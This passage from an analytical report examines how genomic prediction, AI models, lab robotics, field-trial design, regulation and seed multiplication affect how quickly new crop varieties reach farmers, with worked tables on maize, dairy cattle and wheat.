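Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, tested this on a landrace, a traditional farmers' variety that predates modern hybrids. Landraces hold useful genes that modern maize has lost, but they yield too little for breeders to use directly. The researchers trained their model on 419 pure lines, drawn from two landraces and grown at four German sites in 2018 and 2019.

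They then chose nine of the 203 lines from one landrace, crossed them in all 36 combinations and read the DNA of 1,030 descendants. From these they picked 36 plants by prediction alone, crossed them, read the DNA of 1,003 offspring and picked 32 more. They ran no field tests between these steps. Afterwards, in 2023 and 2024, they grew 204 lines from every stage beside seven commercial hybrids, in seven combinations of site and year. Before planting, they crossed each line with the same unrelated line to judge it as a hybrid parent. The table gives the yield of the whole plant, which farmers cut for cattle feed, and an accuracy of 1 would be perfect.

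| Rounds of selection | Dry matter, tonnes per hectare | Shortfall against commercial hybrids | Accuracy with the 2018–19 data | Accuracy after adding lines from the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.90 | 23% | 0.67 | |
| One | 17.95 | 18% | 0.40 | |
| Two | 18.25 | 17% | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Three | 18.55 | 16% | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Yield rose by about 10% in three rounds. The first round, which chose among lines the researchers had tested in the field, added 6%, and each later round added a little under 2%. Conventional selection in maize typically gains 2–4% per cycle, and each cycle takes two to three years. Since maize can complete three generations a year indoors and in winter nurseries, Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues argue that breeders can fit two extra rounds into the same time. If each extra round added as much as the later rounds did, the gain would rise from 2–4% to roughly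 6–8%, or two to three times as much, which is close to what the equation predicts.

The experiment also shows why rapid cycling becomes less effective over time. Prediction accuracy fell by more than half in two rounds, as the plants became less like the lines in the training set. Their predicted values also became much more alike, partly because the whole population descended from nine lines. The model needed new harvest data to stay accurate. For plants in the second round, a model trained on 70 lines from the first round was more accurate (0.51) than one trained on all 419 original lines (0.30). Those 70 lines had to spend two seasons in the field, so breeders still need field trials to keep accuracy up. The trials can run alongside the crossing, so they need not delay each cycle.

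The plants also became taller and flowered later, although the researchers tried to keep height and flowering date constant. Farmers with short growing seasons might not want them for that reason. The group ran this selection only once, without a conventional programme alongside it, and several of its members work for the German seed company KWS. Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025) replicated a companion experiment with the same approach, but they selected for early growth, not yield.

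An older experiment with tropical maize in Mexico shows how much preparation time lowers the annual gain. In *Rapid Cycling Genomic Selection in a Multiparental Tropical Maize Population*, published in 2017, breeders combined 18 elite lines, tested 1,000 families to train the model and then ran two cycles a year. Grain yield rose by 0.225 tonnes per hectare per cycle, or 0.45 tonnes a year during the cycling phase. Averaged over the roughly four and a half years from the first crosses, the gain was 0.1 tonnes a year. American farmers' maize yields have risen slightly faster, by about 0.13 tonnes a year from all causes together. A programme that kept cycling would spread the start-up time over more rounds, provided it kept collecting fresh training data.

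### Corteva's hybrids and Japan's soybeans

The American seed company Corteva ran one of the largest published tests of DNA predictions in maize. According to Science Societies' *The Big BIT maize experiment* (2025), its breeders crossed each of 2,554 lines from 35 populations with three other lines, one early, one medium and one late in maturity. They tested the resulting 7,662 hybrids at 23 locations over three years. Predictions matched field performance well for lines with and without their own field records, and the summary concludes that breeders should base early selection on the predictions.

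This is strong evidence about r on a realistic scale, since the lines came from a working commercial programme, but it does not measure L or the yearly gain. Outsiders cannot easily recheck it because Corteva treats the plant data as trade secrets, according to the *Correction to “The Big BIT maize experiment”* (2026).

Researchers at Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization used their model's predictions to breed new soybean lines. Son and Park describe how the model simulated the offspring of all 18,721 possible crosses among 194 lines and ranked the crosses by expected protein content. The breeders made the recommended crosses and went through two cycles of selection. Six of the eight final lines selected for high protein had more protein than both parents, and six of the eight selected for low protein had significantly less. Selecting in both directions is a good check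 because a favourable season could not push the two groups apart. But the team did not run a conventional programme for comparison, and protein content is usually easier to predict than yield.

### Dairy cattle after 2009

Dairy breeding is the clearest case of prediction shortening the wait for results. A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters. He was at least five years old by the time they had grown up, calved and been milked. In January 2009 the US Department of Agriculture began publishing official DNA-based predictions for Holsteins, the main American dairy breed, which let breeders rank a bull calf soon after birth.

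In 2016, the geneticist Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues found that, over seven years, the average age of the fathers of new breeding bulls had fallen from about seven to under two and a half, and the average age of the mothers from about four to nearly two and a half. Yearly genetic gain rose by 50–100% for milk, fat and protein, and three- to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and udder health. Those last three traits depend only weakly on genes and had been stagnating or getting worse.

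Milk traits improved less than the shorter waits suggest because genes also pass through ordinary cows, whose generation time hardly changed. The benefit on farms has been smaller still. Milk per cow rose from about 20,600 pounds in 2009 to about 24,200 in 2024, according to the USDA. That is 1.1% a year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the previous 15 years. This is partly because farmers increasingly sell fat and protein. The fat content of American milk rose from about 3.7% to 4.2%, so fat per cow grew by about 1.9% a year, somewhat faster than before.

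Crops lack several of the advantages that dairy breeders had. Farmers were already recording the milk of millions of cows for their own use, which gave the model an enormous training set at almost no extra cost. Most of the cows belonged to one closely related breed and lived in fairly similar barns. Dairy breeding also involved an unusually long wait, so there was more time to save. The faster breeding has also sped up inbreeding among Holsteins since 2009.

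### How much of this has reached seed?

Son and Park looked for signs that AI had improved breeding in practice. They cover company programmes at Bayer and KWS, a robot that measured nearly 200,000 maize plots, and a platform from the International Rice Research Institute that ranks possible hybrids. They conclude that "few provide independent evidence of realized genetic gain or consistently shortened breeding cycles." Most of the studies they discuss check predictions against old data or simulations, or improve a single step, such as counting peppers in photographs.

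The maize and cattle results do show realised gain, but they are limited evidence about commercial crops. The maize gains came from research populations that yield less than varieties on sale, and the cattle gains came from a different kind of breeding. Seed companies hold most of the evidence on commercial crops and have little reason to publish it, but farm yields give an indirect check. Large seed companies have used genomic selection in maize for roughly fifteen years, and American maize yields have kept rising by about two bushels an acre a year. If the companies had tripled their rate of genetic gain early on, yields should show some of the increase by now, though a run of bad weather could hide part of it. More likely, the companies have used genomic predictions mainly to pick better candidates, while keeping breeding cycles of several years.

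Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Identification of Genes Accurately Predicting Fiber Length for AI-Powered Gene-Based Breeding* that their method is "5–8 years or 50–80% faster" than current DNA-based breeding. It uses the genes that control a trait instead of thousands of DNA markers of unknown function, and a computer designs the crosses. But in this study they only predicted the fibre length of existing cotton lines, with accuracies of 0.75 to 0.89, and did not breed new ones.

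Even these accuracies are probably too high. Ye and colleagues examined 14,940 DNA differences, or markers, within their fibre genes in 254 cotton varieties and kept the 475 that were associated with fibre length at the usual 5% significance threshold. If none of the markers had mattered, about 750 would still have passed on average. The researchers then used the 475 to predict fibre length in the same 254 varieties, so they tested the model on data they had already used to choose its markers. They did the same with a second population in Texas, choosing markers with the Texas measurements and then predicting those measurements. Son and Park warn against this kind of leak and advise choosing markers using the training lines alone. Ye and colleagues have separate evidence, from gene activity and mutations, that the genes affect fibre, so the approach may still have merit.

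The claim that gene-based breeding saves five to eight years rests on other work, including Zhang (2024), *Gene-based Breeding (GBB), a novel discipline of biological science and technology*, which compares two schedules. With gene-based breeding, a pure-line variety enters multi-site trials in year 5 instead of year 9, and a hybrid in year 2 instead of year 4. These savings of four and two years are smaller than the claim. Zhang, a co-author of the cotton study, drew the schedules to show how a programme might run, and nobody timed a real one. The slower schedule also grows only one generation a year, so speed breeding alone would remove much of the difference. Both schedules still need trials and registration. If those take 6.5 years, as in the table above, the total for a pure-line variety falls from 14.5 years to 10.5, a cut of 28%.

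The method also relies on finding the ideal plant among the second-generation offspring of a single cross, which becomes less likely as the number of genes grows. Ye and colleagues calculate that for six genes, about one seedling in 2,048 has the right combination. For twenty genes in pure form, the chance would be about one in a trillion. Zhang estimates that more than a thousand genes influence yield. Even if breeders knew every gene's effect, they would still need many rounds of crossing to bring the good versions together.

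### How much yield growth comes from breeding

Faster breeding speeds up only the part of yield growth that comes from genes. To measure that part, researchers grow old and new varieties side by side with the same care and compare the difference with the rise in farmers' yields. The American maize breeder Donald Duvick reviewed such trials in 2005 and attributed about half of the increase in yields since the 1930s to breeding and half to better management. He thought neither would have achieved much alone. For example, modern hybrids tolerate crowding, which helps only if farmers plant them closer together.

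Other studies found very different shares for breeding. On the irrigated Nebraska fields, Rizzo and colleagues attributed 48% of the gain between 2005 and 2018 to weather and 39% to farming practice. They attributed the remaining 13% to genetics, so any error in the other two figures affects that one too. For wheat in Britain, Ian Mackay and colleagues (2011) credited breeding with at least 88% of the growth in yields since 1982. In France, Nadine Brisson and colleagues (2010) found that wheat varieties kept improving after the mid-1990s but farmers' yields stopped rising, mainly because hotter and drier weather cancelled the gain.

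The shares differ partly because they depend on how much other factors raised yields. Good weather in Nebraska also raised yields, which made the share due to genetics smaller. British farmers already used plenty of fertiliser by the 1980s, so little except breeding was left to raise yields. Breeding can therefore account for 88% of yield growth even when that growth is quite slow.

American maize yields now grow by about 1.1% a year. The table shows what would happen if breeders tripled their genetic gain, as the illustrative fast programme does, and everything else continued as before.

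| Share of yield growth from genetics | Yield growth now | Yield growth with triple the genetic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (irrigated Nebraska maize) | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 50% (American maize since the 1930s) | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 88% (British wheat) | 1.1% | 3.0% |

At 3% a year, yields would double in about 23 years instead of 63. That would be a very large change for a world that wants more food from less land. But 3% is about a tenth of the rate of explosive growth, and farmers would see no gains until the first faster-bred varieties had passed their trials.

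## Can automated laboratories and simulations replace field trials?

Once breeders cut inbreeding to a single year, multi-environment trials become the longest stage in developing a new variety, taking four to five of about seven and a half years. Laboratory robots and AI models now do much of the work before those trials. Whether they can also shorten the trials depends on how well cells, seedlings and simulations predict a crop's yield on a farm.

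### What robots do before planting

Researchers who engineer plants design a change to the DNA, build it, test it and use the result to design the next change. The Center for Advanced Bioenergy and Bioproducts Innovation (CABBI), which develops oil-rich grasses for fuel, runs parts of this cycle in a robotic laboratory at the University of Illinois. Lunn, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons From CABBI*, report that the robots assemble 96 DNA constructs at a time. In one project, the researchers used an AI model trained on natural protein sequences to engineer two proteins. They tested about 1,000 variants in four weeks, in four rounds so that each round's results could guide the next.

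Robots can also test genes in living plant cells. The Illinois system strips the walls from leaf cells, inserts or edits genes, and measures the oils in single cells. Kamble (2025), in *FAST-PB*, reports that these oils were consistent with those in the leaves and seeds of whole engineered plants. Cell tests can be very large. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* reports that researchers used maize cells to measure the strength of 79,000 natural promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. Others put two million synthetic control sequences into parsley cells to find the ones that respond to stress. AI models can learn from such data to design DNA that switches a gene on only in a chosen tissue.

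Reading DNA is now a small part of the work. Son and Park describe a supercomputer that analysed the genomes of 849 pepper lines in 6.7 days, when one step alone would have taken an ordinary laboratory server about 716 days. At Berkeley Lab in California, software finds gaps in a model of how plants grow with microbes, then chooses and runs experiments to fill them. This has made the model's predictions of plant weight more than 30% more accurate.

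Crossing some crops still takes a lot of hand work. To cross two tomatoes, a technician removes the male parts of each flower before they shed pollen, then dabs another plant's pollen on the stigma, which sits deep inside the flower. *Engineering Crop Flower Morphology Facilitates Robotization of Cross-Pollination and Speed Breeding* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tomato flower changed to suit a robot. The researchers edited the tomato's genes so that it made no usable pollen and its stigma stuck out, then trained a wheeled robot to find and pollinate the stigmas. The robot was about as efficient as people, and it can work all night. The researchers produced the same flower shape in soybeans, which could make hybrid soybeans easier to breed.

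According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Crop Matchmakers* (2025), hand pollination makes up over 25% of the cost of breeding fresh-market tomatoes in China. If robots did it for free, the same budget would pay for about a third more breeding. But the seeds would take just as long to ripen, so robots would save money and labour without shortening a generation.

Chemical companies use AI in a similar way to look for pesticides. A generative model trained on known molecules proposes new ones, other software estimates how well each would block a protein that the pest needs, and chemists make the best candidates and test them on weeds, insects or fungi. In 2016 the consultancy Phillips McDougall estimated that companies screened about 160,000 molecules for every new pesticide they brought to market, and that it took about eleven years from first making a molecule to first selling it. Field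 trials and safety studies, some of which feed animals the chemical for two years, take up much of that time. A better search for molecules could therefore avoid a lot of wasted screening, but it would shorten only the early part of the process.

### The wait for a whole plant

For plant engineers, the slowest laboratory step is now growing a whole plant from an engineered cell. This takes 8 to 12 months for sorghum, and Lunn and colleagues report that a newer method, which uses a plant virus to deliver the editing tools, saves about three months. Suppose one engineering cycle takes a month to design and test proteins, ten months to grow an engineered plant and five months for a field season. Eliminating the time spent on proteins would shorten the 16-month cycle by about 6%, while saving three months on growing the plant would shorten it by 19%.

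The Illinois system still relied on people to move lumps of engineered tissue onto the medium where they form shoots, but robots are starting on this step too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Engineers, plant biologists automate plant transformation for faster discovery* describes a robot that finds suitable tissue on a live plant, cuts it out, treats it and places it on a nutrient medium. The laboratory projects that the system could make the process a hundred times more efficient, measured by the number of samples, but each sample still needs weeks to grow. Simple plants are much quicker to handle. *Semi‐automated workflow for high‐throughput Agrobacterium‐mediated plant transformation* describes a method that could let one worker produce up to a hundred engineered liverworts a month, but these small, moss-like plants are not crops.

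Breeders may do better to avoid tissue culture altogether. In *Virus-induced transgene- and tissue culture-free heritable genome editing in tomato*, Liu, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a virus to edit tomato plants directly, and the plants passed the edits on to their offspring. If breeders could do this in the main grain crops, the laboratory part of the loop would take little longer than one plant generation, and the field season would then be the slowest step.

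### Which results carry over to the field

CABBI's oil-rich sorghum shows what laboratory tests can miss. In a greenhouse, the engineered plants stored oil equal to about 2.5% of the dry weight of their leaves. In Nebraska fields, the best lines reached 5.5%, so the greenhouse tests showed the direction of the effect but less than half its size. The researchers found no loss of growth in their first field trials, which ran over several years, but larger trials with more repeats across Nebraska and Illinois showed that some lines produced about 18% less plant matter. Sugar cane engineered in a similar way lost up to 52%, although the idea had worked in tobacco without any loss.

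The losses differed between grain sorghum and sweet sorghum, and the researchers do not yet know exactly what causes them. Cells in a dish can make oil, but they do not compete with neighbouring plants for light or keep growing through dry weather.

Speed-breeding chambers are a better guide than cells, but only for some traits. The table draws on Mladenov and colleagues.

| Trait | Agreement between growth chamber and field |
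|---|---|
| Fusarium head blight in wheat | Very close (correlation 0.92) |
| Leaf rust in wheat | Close (R² of 0.77, a correlation of about 0.88) |
| Plant height, growth rate, leaf wax, pod shattering in rapeseed | Strong |
| Awn length and spikelets per ear in wheat | None in one study |
| Yield and drought tolerance | Breeders cannot judge them without field tests |

Disease resistance measured indoors often carries over to the field because breeders can give every plant the same dose of a fungus, and a few genes may decide the result. Yield, however, depends on thousands of genes and on the conditions the crop meets over months of growth. Growth chambers are useful to breeders because their conditions are uniform, but for the same reason they can't show how varieties respond to different soils and weather.

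### Why a season at many sites is not enough

A trial is reliable if the differences it measures between varieties are mostly real. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* gives the reliability of a trial in which every variety grows at l sites for y years, with r plots at each site:

H² = VG / (VG + VGL/l + VGY/y + VGLY/(l·y) + Ve/(l·y·r))

- VG is the variance of the varieties' true average yields, the differences that breeders want to find.
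- VGL measures how much varieties differ in their response to particular sites, as when one variety always does better on sandy soil.
- VGY measures how much they differ in their response to particular years, across all sites. In a dry summer, for example, drought-tolerant varieties may do better everywhere.
- VGLY covers responses particular to one site in one year, such as a heatwave that strikes while only the early varieties are flowering.
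- Ve is the noise between plots, from patchy soil, uneven sowing or hungry deer.

A reliability of 1 means that the trial measured the varieties perfectly, and 0 means that all the measured differences were due to chance. Breeders can shrink every unwanted term except VGY/y by adding sites. If the whole region has a dry summer, a thousand sites will measure very precisely how the varieties perform in that summer, but won't show how they would perform in a wet one.

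Suppose the variance among varieties (VG) is 1, the variety-by-site variance (VGL) and variety-by-year variance (VGY) are both 0.5, the variety-by-site-by-year variance (VGLY) is 1, and the plot error variance (Ve) is 2, with two plots of each variety at each site. Testing at ten sites for one year gives a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.57. Adding sites shrinks every term except VG and VGY, so the reliability of a one-year trial cannot exceed 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. With three years of trials, the limit rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5/3), or 0.86.

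Real maize has smaller differences between years. *Structured multimodal deep learning improves genomic prediction in future environments* (Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis, 2026) breaks down the variation in yield from 2014 to 2021 in Genomes to Fields, a large public trial network in North America. Differences in varieties' average performance accounted for 5.2% of the variation. Varieties' responses to sites accounted for 1.8%, to years for 1.4%, and to particular sites in particular years for 6.0%. Noise accounted for 26.2%, and most of the rest arose because some places and years were better for maize. The table puts these numbers into the formula, again with two plots per site.

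| Trial | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 10 sites | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Example, 100 sites | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Example, unlimited sites | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Real maize, 10 sites | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Real maize, 100 sites | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Real maize, unlimited sites | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

In the real data, a breeder with enough money could learn almost as much in one year at 100 sites as in three years at ten. But these maize hybrids were quite diverse, and a company's finalists are more alike because its breeders have already dropped the weak ones. If the genetic variance (VG) were half as large and the other terms were unchanged, one year of trials could not exceed 0.65.

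### More seasons in a calendar year

Breeders can fit in an extra season by using both hemispheres, for example by testing maize in Iowa from May to October and in Argentina from October to March. If the Argentine season counted as a full extra year, the one-year ceiling in the example would rise from 0.67 to 0.80. It probably counts for less, because the soils and diseases differ and many crops time their flowering by day length. Breeders could check how much it counts by comparing the rankings from Argentina with the same varieties' later results at home over several years.

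Sites in contrasting climates can also stand in for unusual years. Seed companies test for drought in places with almost no summer rain, where they can control the plants' water through irrigation. But a dry site reproduces only the kinds of bad year that breeders have anticipated, and a steady shortage of water is different from a wet spring followed by a hot, dry July. Choosing sites carefully still helps. Food Online's *From Rice Fields To Accelerating Vegetable Breeding* describes a study by Kashish Grover, a doctoral student at North Carolina State University, that identified the best places to test pickling cucumbers in current and projected future climates.

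Field robots could lower a different term in the formula, Ve, by helping breeders correct for patchy soil. They could also make trials cheaper. TerraSentia, the robot that measured nearly 200,000 plots, drives between the rows and uses cameras and other sensors. In the real maize data, removing all the noise from a one-year trial at ten sites would raise its reliability from 0.60 to 0.70. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* calls this upper limit the maximum possible heritability, and adding more plots at those sites would not raise it.

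Noise makes small yield improvements hard for breeders to detect. According to *LSTM-attention-guided graph neural networks for integrated genotype–Environment modeling in maize yield prediction*, yields of the same hybrid at the same site in the same year typically had a standard deviation of 0.93 tonnes per hectare between plots, about a tenth of the average yield. To detect a 2% difference between two hybrids with reasonable confidence, a breeder would need at least 190 plots of each. With enough money and robots, a breeder can run that many plots in one season.

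### Predicting a year that has not happened

Breeders could also save years by simulating field trials. A crop model calculates a plant's growth day by day from the sunshine, temperature, rain and soil, so a breeder could in principle run a new variety through fifty years of past weather in an afternoon. But the breeder first has to find out how that variety responds to these conditions, either by measuring its responses in the field or by predicting them from its DNA.

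Genomes to Fields tested the DNA approach in a public contest, in which teams used its 2014–2021 trials to predict maize yields at 26 sites in 2022. Only 8% of the hybrids had been grown in the network before (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024, *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition*). However, the organisers gave the teams the 2022 season's weather, which nobody would know at planting time, so the task was easier than real forecasting.

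Potze and colleagues later built a neural network that separates the effects of genes, environments and their interactions. They compared it with a standard linear model on the contest data. The figures below are correlations between predicted yields and actual yields that were left out of the training data.

| What the models predicted for a new year | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
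| Yields across all sites | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Ranking of hybrids within a site, known hybrids | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Ranking of hybrids within a site, new hybrids | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Interactions between new hybrids and new environments | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Much of the 0.63 comes from predicting which sites will have high yields, which does not help a breeder choose between two hybrids at the same site. Rankings of hybrids within a site matter more, and they are much less accurate for new hybrids, though noise in the plot data makes them look worse than they are. Even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with yields from single plots.

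Breeders run trials to learn how hybrids and environments interact, and the models predicted almost none of that interaction. Potze and colleagues estimate that noise would limit even a perfect model to a correlation of 0.51, so their correlation of 0.07 captures only about 2% of the interaction variance that a model could explain. Accuracy fell sharply in new environments, but not for new hybrids in environments that were in the training data. This suggests that the models are poor at predicting how plants respond to weather and soil, and that sequencing more DNA would do little to fix this.

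Progress has been slow by the standards of other AI contests. The winner's typical error in 2022 was 2.46 tonnes per hectare, and the new network lowered it to 2.40, still a quarter of the average yield. The gap between 0.07 and 0.51 leaves plenty of room for a better model, and more data would help too. *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer training set with about 180,000 plots and 5,205 hybrids, but these come from only 272 combinations of site and year, the number that matters most for learning about weather. Most of the interaction variance is specific to particular sites in particular years, so breeders could speed up the learning by planting at more sites, without waiting for more years.

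Seed companies have far more data than public researchers. Syngenta's *How AI is helping predict hybrid corn performance before planting* describes Pyrgos, a model the company trained on more than a million hybrids and tens of millions of data points collected over more than a decade. Syngenta says Pyrgos can simulate how any hybrid would perform in any environment with "unprecedented accuracy". The company may well be ahead of public researchers, but outsiders cannot judge its claim without comparing the model's predictions with actual harvests.

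Bayer uses what it calls digital twins, sets of models that combine climate, weather, geography and genetics to simulate crop performance on any given acre. Julia Honold, its North American breeding lead, expects AI, gene editing and better prediction together to raise genetic gain as sharply as the first hybrids did. But she also says in *The Race to Accelerate Genetic Gain* (Nielson, 2026) that testing remains essential and that "testing in many environmental scenarios is the most expensive thing we do". That expense would give Bayer a strong reason to drop most trials if its simulations could already replace them.

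Mani, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) review research on millets, a group of drought-hardy cereals, in *Deciphering plant stress resilience in different millet crops*. They describe digital twins as a proposed framework, not an established breeding technology. Breeders have many of the components, such as drone measurements and predictions from DNA, but nobody has shown in millets that a continuously updated model combining them can guide selection.

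### How short trials could become

Breeders could shorten trials a good deal without a better model by spreading the same number of plots over more sites and fewer years. The table uses the real maize variances and 200 plots per variety. Accuracy, the r in the breeder's equation, is the square root of reliability.

| Design | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 sites for four years | 0.89 | 0.95 |
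| 50 sites for two years | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 100 sites for one year | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Cutting testing from four years to one lowers its accuracy by about 8%. If the variety chosen after four years would be 5% better than the average candidate, the one chosen after one year would be about 4.6% better. But farmers would get it three years sooner, which is worth about 3% in a programme that improves by 1% a year. For average yield, shorter trials seem worthwhile, even if the finalists are more alike than these hybrids.

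Breeders have good reasons to spread trials over several years. They usually start with thousands of lines on a few plots each and give more plots to the survivors every year. Testing 5,000 lines on 200 plots each in one season would take a million plots, more than five times as many as Genomes to Fields has grown in a decade. DNA predictions could remove most of the weak lines first. If that left 250 lines, a one-year trial would need 50,000 plots, which a large company could afford for an important crop but most public programmes could not.

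Extra years of trials also give farmers limited protection against rare disasters. By 1970, most American maize carried a form of male sterility that saved seed companies the work of removing tassels, the plants' male flowers. These hybrids had done well for years before a new strain of leaf blight attacked plants with that trait and destroyed about 15% of the national crop. Another year or two of trials would probably not have caught the problem, because the strain was not yet common.

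Two years of trials therefore seem feasible for major crops, and one year may be enough for choosing parents. With a year of inbreeding and two years for seed increase and registration, developing a variety would take about five years instead of eleven or twelve, a 2.3-fold speedup. Nearly all of the remaining time would depend on growing seasons. Eliminating trials would require models that predict interactions far better than any publicly tested so far.

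Seed companies could provide strong evidence for shorter trials by registering predictions for named varieties before planting and letting independent trials check them over several years, including at least one unusual year. Breeders could also select one group of varieties after a single year of trials plus simulation, select another after the usual four or five years of trials, and grow the two groups side by side. If the groups yielded the same in good and bad years, and the correlation for interactions in public contests rose from 0.07 to 0.3 or more, the case for skipping years would be much stronger.

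## How much of the delay comes from approval and adoption?

A seed company that trusted its simulations enough to drop a year of trials would still have to get government approval, grow enough seed to sell and persuade farmers to buy it. Of these steps, only growing the seed is physically limited. Governments and farmers control the other delays and could in principle shorten them.

### Official tests for ordinary varieties

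In Britain and the EU, a company may sell a new variety of a major crop only once it is on an official list. Examiners grow the variety to check that it is distinct from known ones, uniform from plant to plant and stable when it reproduces. The British government's *DUS protocols for testing plant varieties* puts this test at two years or two growing cycles for most species, and up to four years for grasses. For farm crops, the variety must also prove its value in trials against listed varieties, normally for at least two years, according to APHA's *VCU protocols and procedures for testing agricultural crops* (2025). The two tests can run side by side, so together they take about two years. Some of this testing replaces trials that breeders would have run anyway.

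The United States has no such list for most crops. A breeder who wants patent-like rights over a variety must show that it is distinct, uniform and stable, but USDA's *Application Requirements* allows trials at two sites in a single year. American companies still test maize hybrids for several years before selling them, because they lose customers when a hybrid fails in farmers' fields. Abolishing Europe's official trials would therefore probably save less than the full two years.

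The second year of value trials also shows how varieties respond to different weather. The distinctness test would be easier to speed up, since a DNA comparison takes days, but examiners still rely mainly on how the plants look. In June 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new seed law that keeps value trials mandatory for farm crops. The Council of the EU (2026) expects the law to apply four years after it enters into force.

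### Modified crops and new pesticides

Genetically modified (GM) crops take much longer. The research firm AgbioInvestor surveyed four large developers (BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta) about traits they launched in 2017–2022. On average, a trait took 16.5 years to go from discovery to sale, up from 13.1 years a decade earlier, according to AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022). Regulation accounted for 37.6% of the cost and 51.1% of the time. The 51.1% is a share of the summed lengths of stages that partly overlap, as *Introduction and scientific justification of data transportability for confined field testing* explains, so it can't be converted directly into years.

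The average cost of a trait fell by $21 million over the same decade, to about $115 million. The earlier total was $136 million, including $35 million for regulation, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*. Regulation now costs about $43 million, so all other costs fell from about $101 million to $72 million. Companies spent much less on inventing and developing traits, which is the saving most directly expected from AI, but farmers waited over three years longer for them.

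The survey's sponsor, CropLife International, represents these companies and campaigns for lighter rules. The survey also covered only traits approved for planting in two countries and for import into at least five. Approval in one market costs far less, with the policy scholar Peter Phillips putting the average at $7.8 million across about 50 studies. Two non-profit institutes expected to develop a blight-resistant potato for poor farmers for $1.3–1.5 million in total, but they still expected it to take eight or nine years.

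Pesticides have become slightly quicker to develop. A 2026 AgbioInvestor study, also for CropLife, found that a new active ingredient took 11.4 years on average to reach the market in 2020–2023, down from 12.3 years in 2014–2019 (Food Industry Network, *Getting new pesticides to market still a long and expensive process*). The average cost was $307 million, including about $59 million for field development (AgroLatam, *Crops Protection*). This decline in development time contradicts the headline of *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (Bueno, 2026), which attributes longer development times to regulation.

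Some of the delay comes from products waiting for review. According to the European Parliament's *Report on ensuring the faster registration and uptake of biological control agents*, companies are expected to submit more than 100 requests for living or naturally derived pest controls by 2028, and approval may not come before 2031 to 2037. More reviewers could shorten that wait without any change in the biology.

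### What Europe changed in June 2026

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at chosen points and need not leave any foreign gene behind. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which can add tens of millions of euros to the cost of a variety (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation on "new genomic techniques" that exempts many of these plants. The European Commission says the regulation will apply from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling, and the old rules hold until then.

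The exemption covers Category 1 plants, whose few small genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a breeder who wants to run a field trial sends DNA evidence to a national authority, which has 30 working days to report whether the plant qualifies. The Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the authority must decide within another ten working days, so the whole check takes about eleven weeks. Breeders can then use the plant in ordinary crosses without a new check, because the offspring keep its status.

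Category 1 plants still have to pass the official variety tests, and their seed must carry an "NGT-1" label. Organic farmers cannot use them. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify for Category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Most GM crops today have one or both of these traits. Edited plants that do not qualify for Category 1 fall into Category 2 and need GMO authorisation.

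The Commission must still decide exactly what evidence breeders have to supply. *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026), written for the campaign group GMWatch, argues that the Category 1 criteria are not adequate on their own. Stricter evidence rules would reduce the time saved.

Mladenov and colleagues expect the reform, together with speed breeding, to cut the time from an edit to a registered variety "from decades to a few years". That is plausible for a single edit in a variety that farmers already grow, since breeders know how the rest of the plant behaves. But even countries with lighter rules have few edited crops. Regnault-Roger and colleagues count more than 1,000 editing studies in 72 plant species, but only about ten edited varieties approved for sale, in the United States, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines. Part of the reason may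 be that 92% of the edits are small changes that typically disable a gene. Such edits suit traits controlled by a few genes, but yield depends on many.

### From ten kilograms to a million hectares

After the trials, a breeder may have only a few kilograms of a new variety. The seed then has to multiply in the field, and the time this takes depends on the multiplication rate, the number of usable grains harvested for each grain sown:

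seed after n seasons = starting seed × (multiplication rate)ⁿ

A wheat grower who sows 150 kilograms per hectare and harvests six tonnes gets 40 grains for each one sown. If cleaning, rejected fields and poor germination remove a quarter of them, 30 are left. At that rate, 10 kilograms of seed become 300 kilograms after one season, 9 tonnes after two, 270 tonnes after three, 8,100 after four and 243,000 after five. Planting a million hectares takes 150,000 tonnes, so the fifth harvest is the first large enough. The table repeats the calculation for other crops, using round figures.

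| Crop | Seed sown, kg per hectare | Multiplication rate after losses | Seed for a million hectares, tonnes | Seasons, starting from 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 20 | 100 | 20,000 | 4 |
| Soybeans | 60 | 40 | 60,000 | 5 |
| Wheat | 150 | 30 | 150,000 | 5 |
| Potatoes | 2,500 | 10 | 2,500,000 | 9 |

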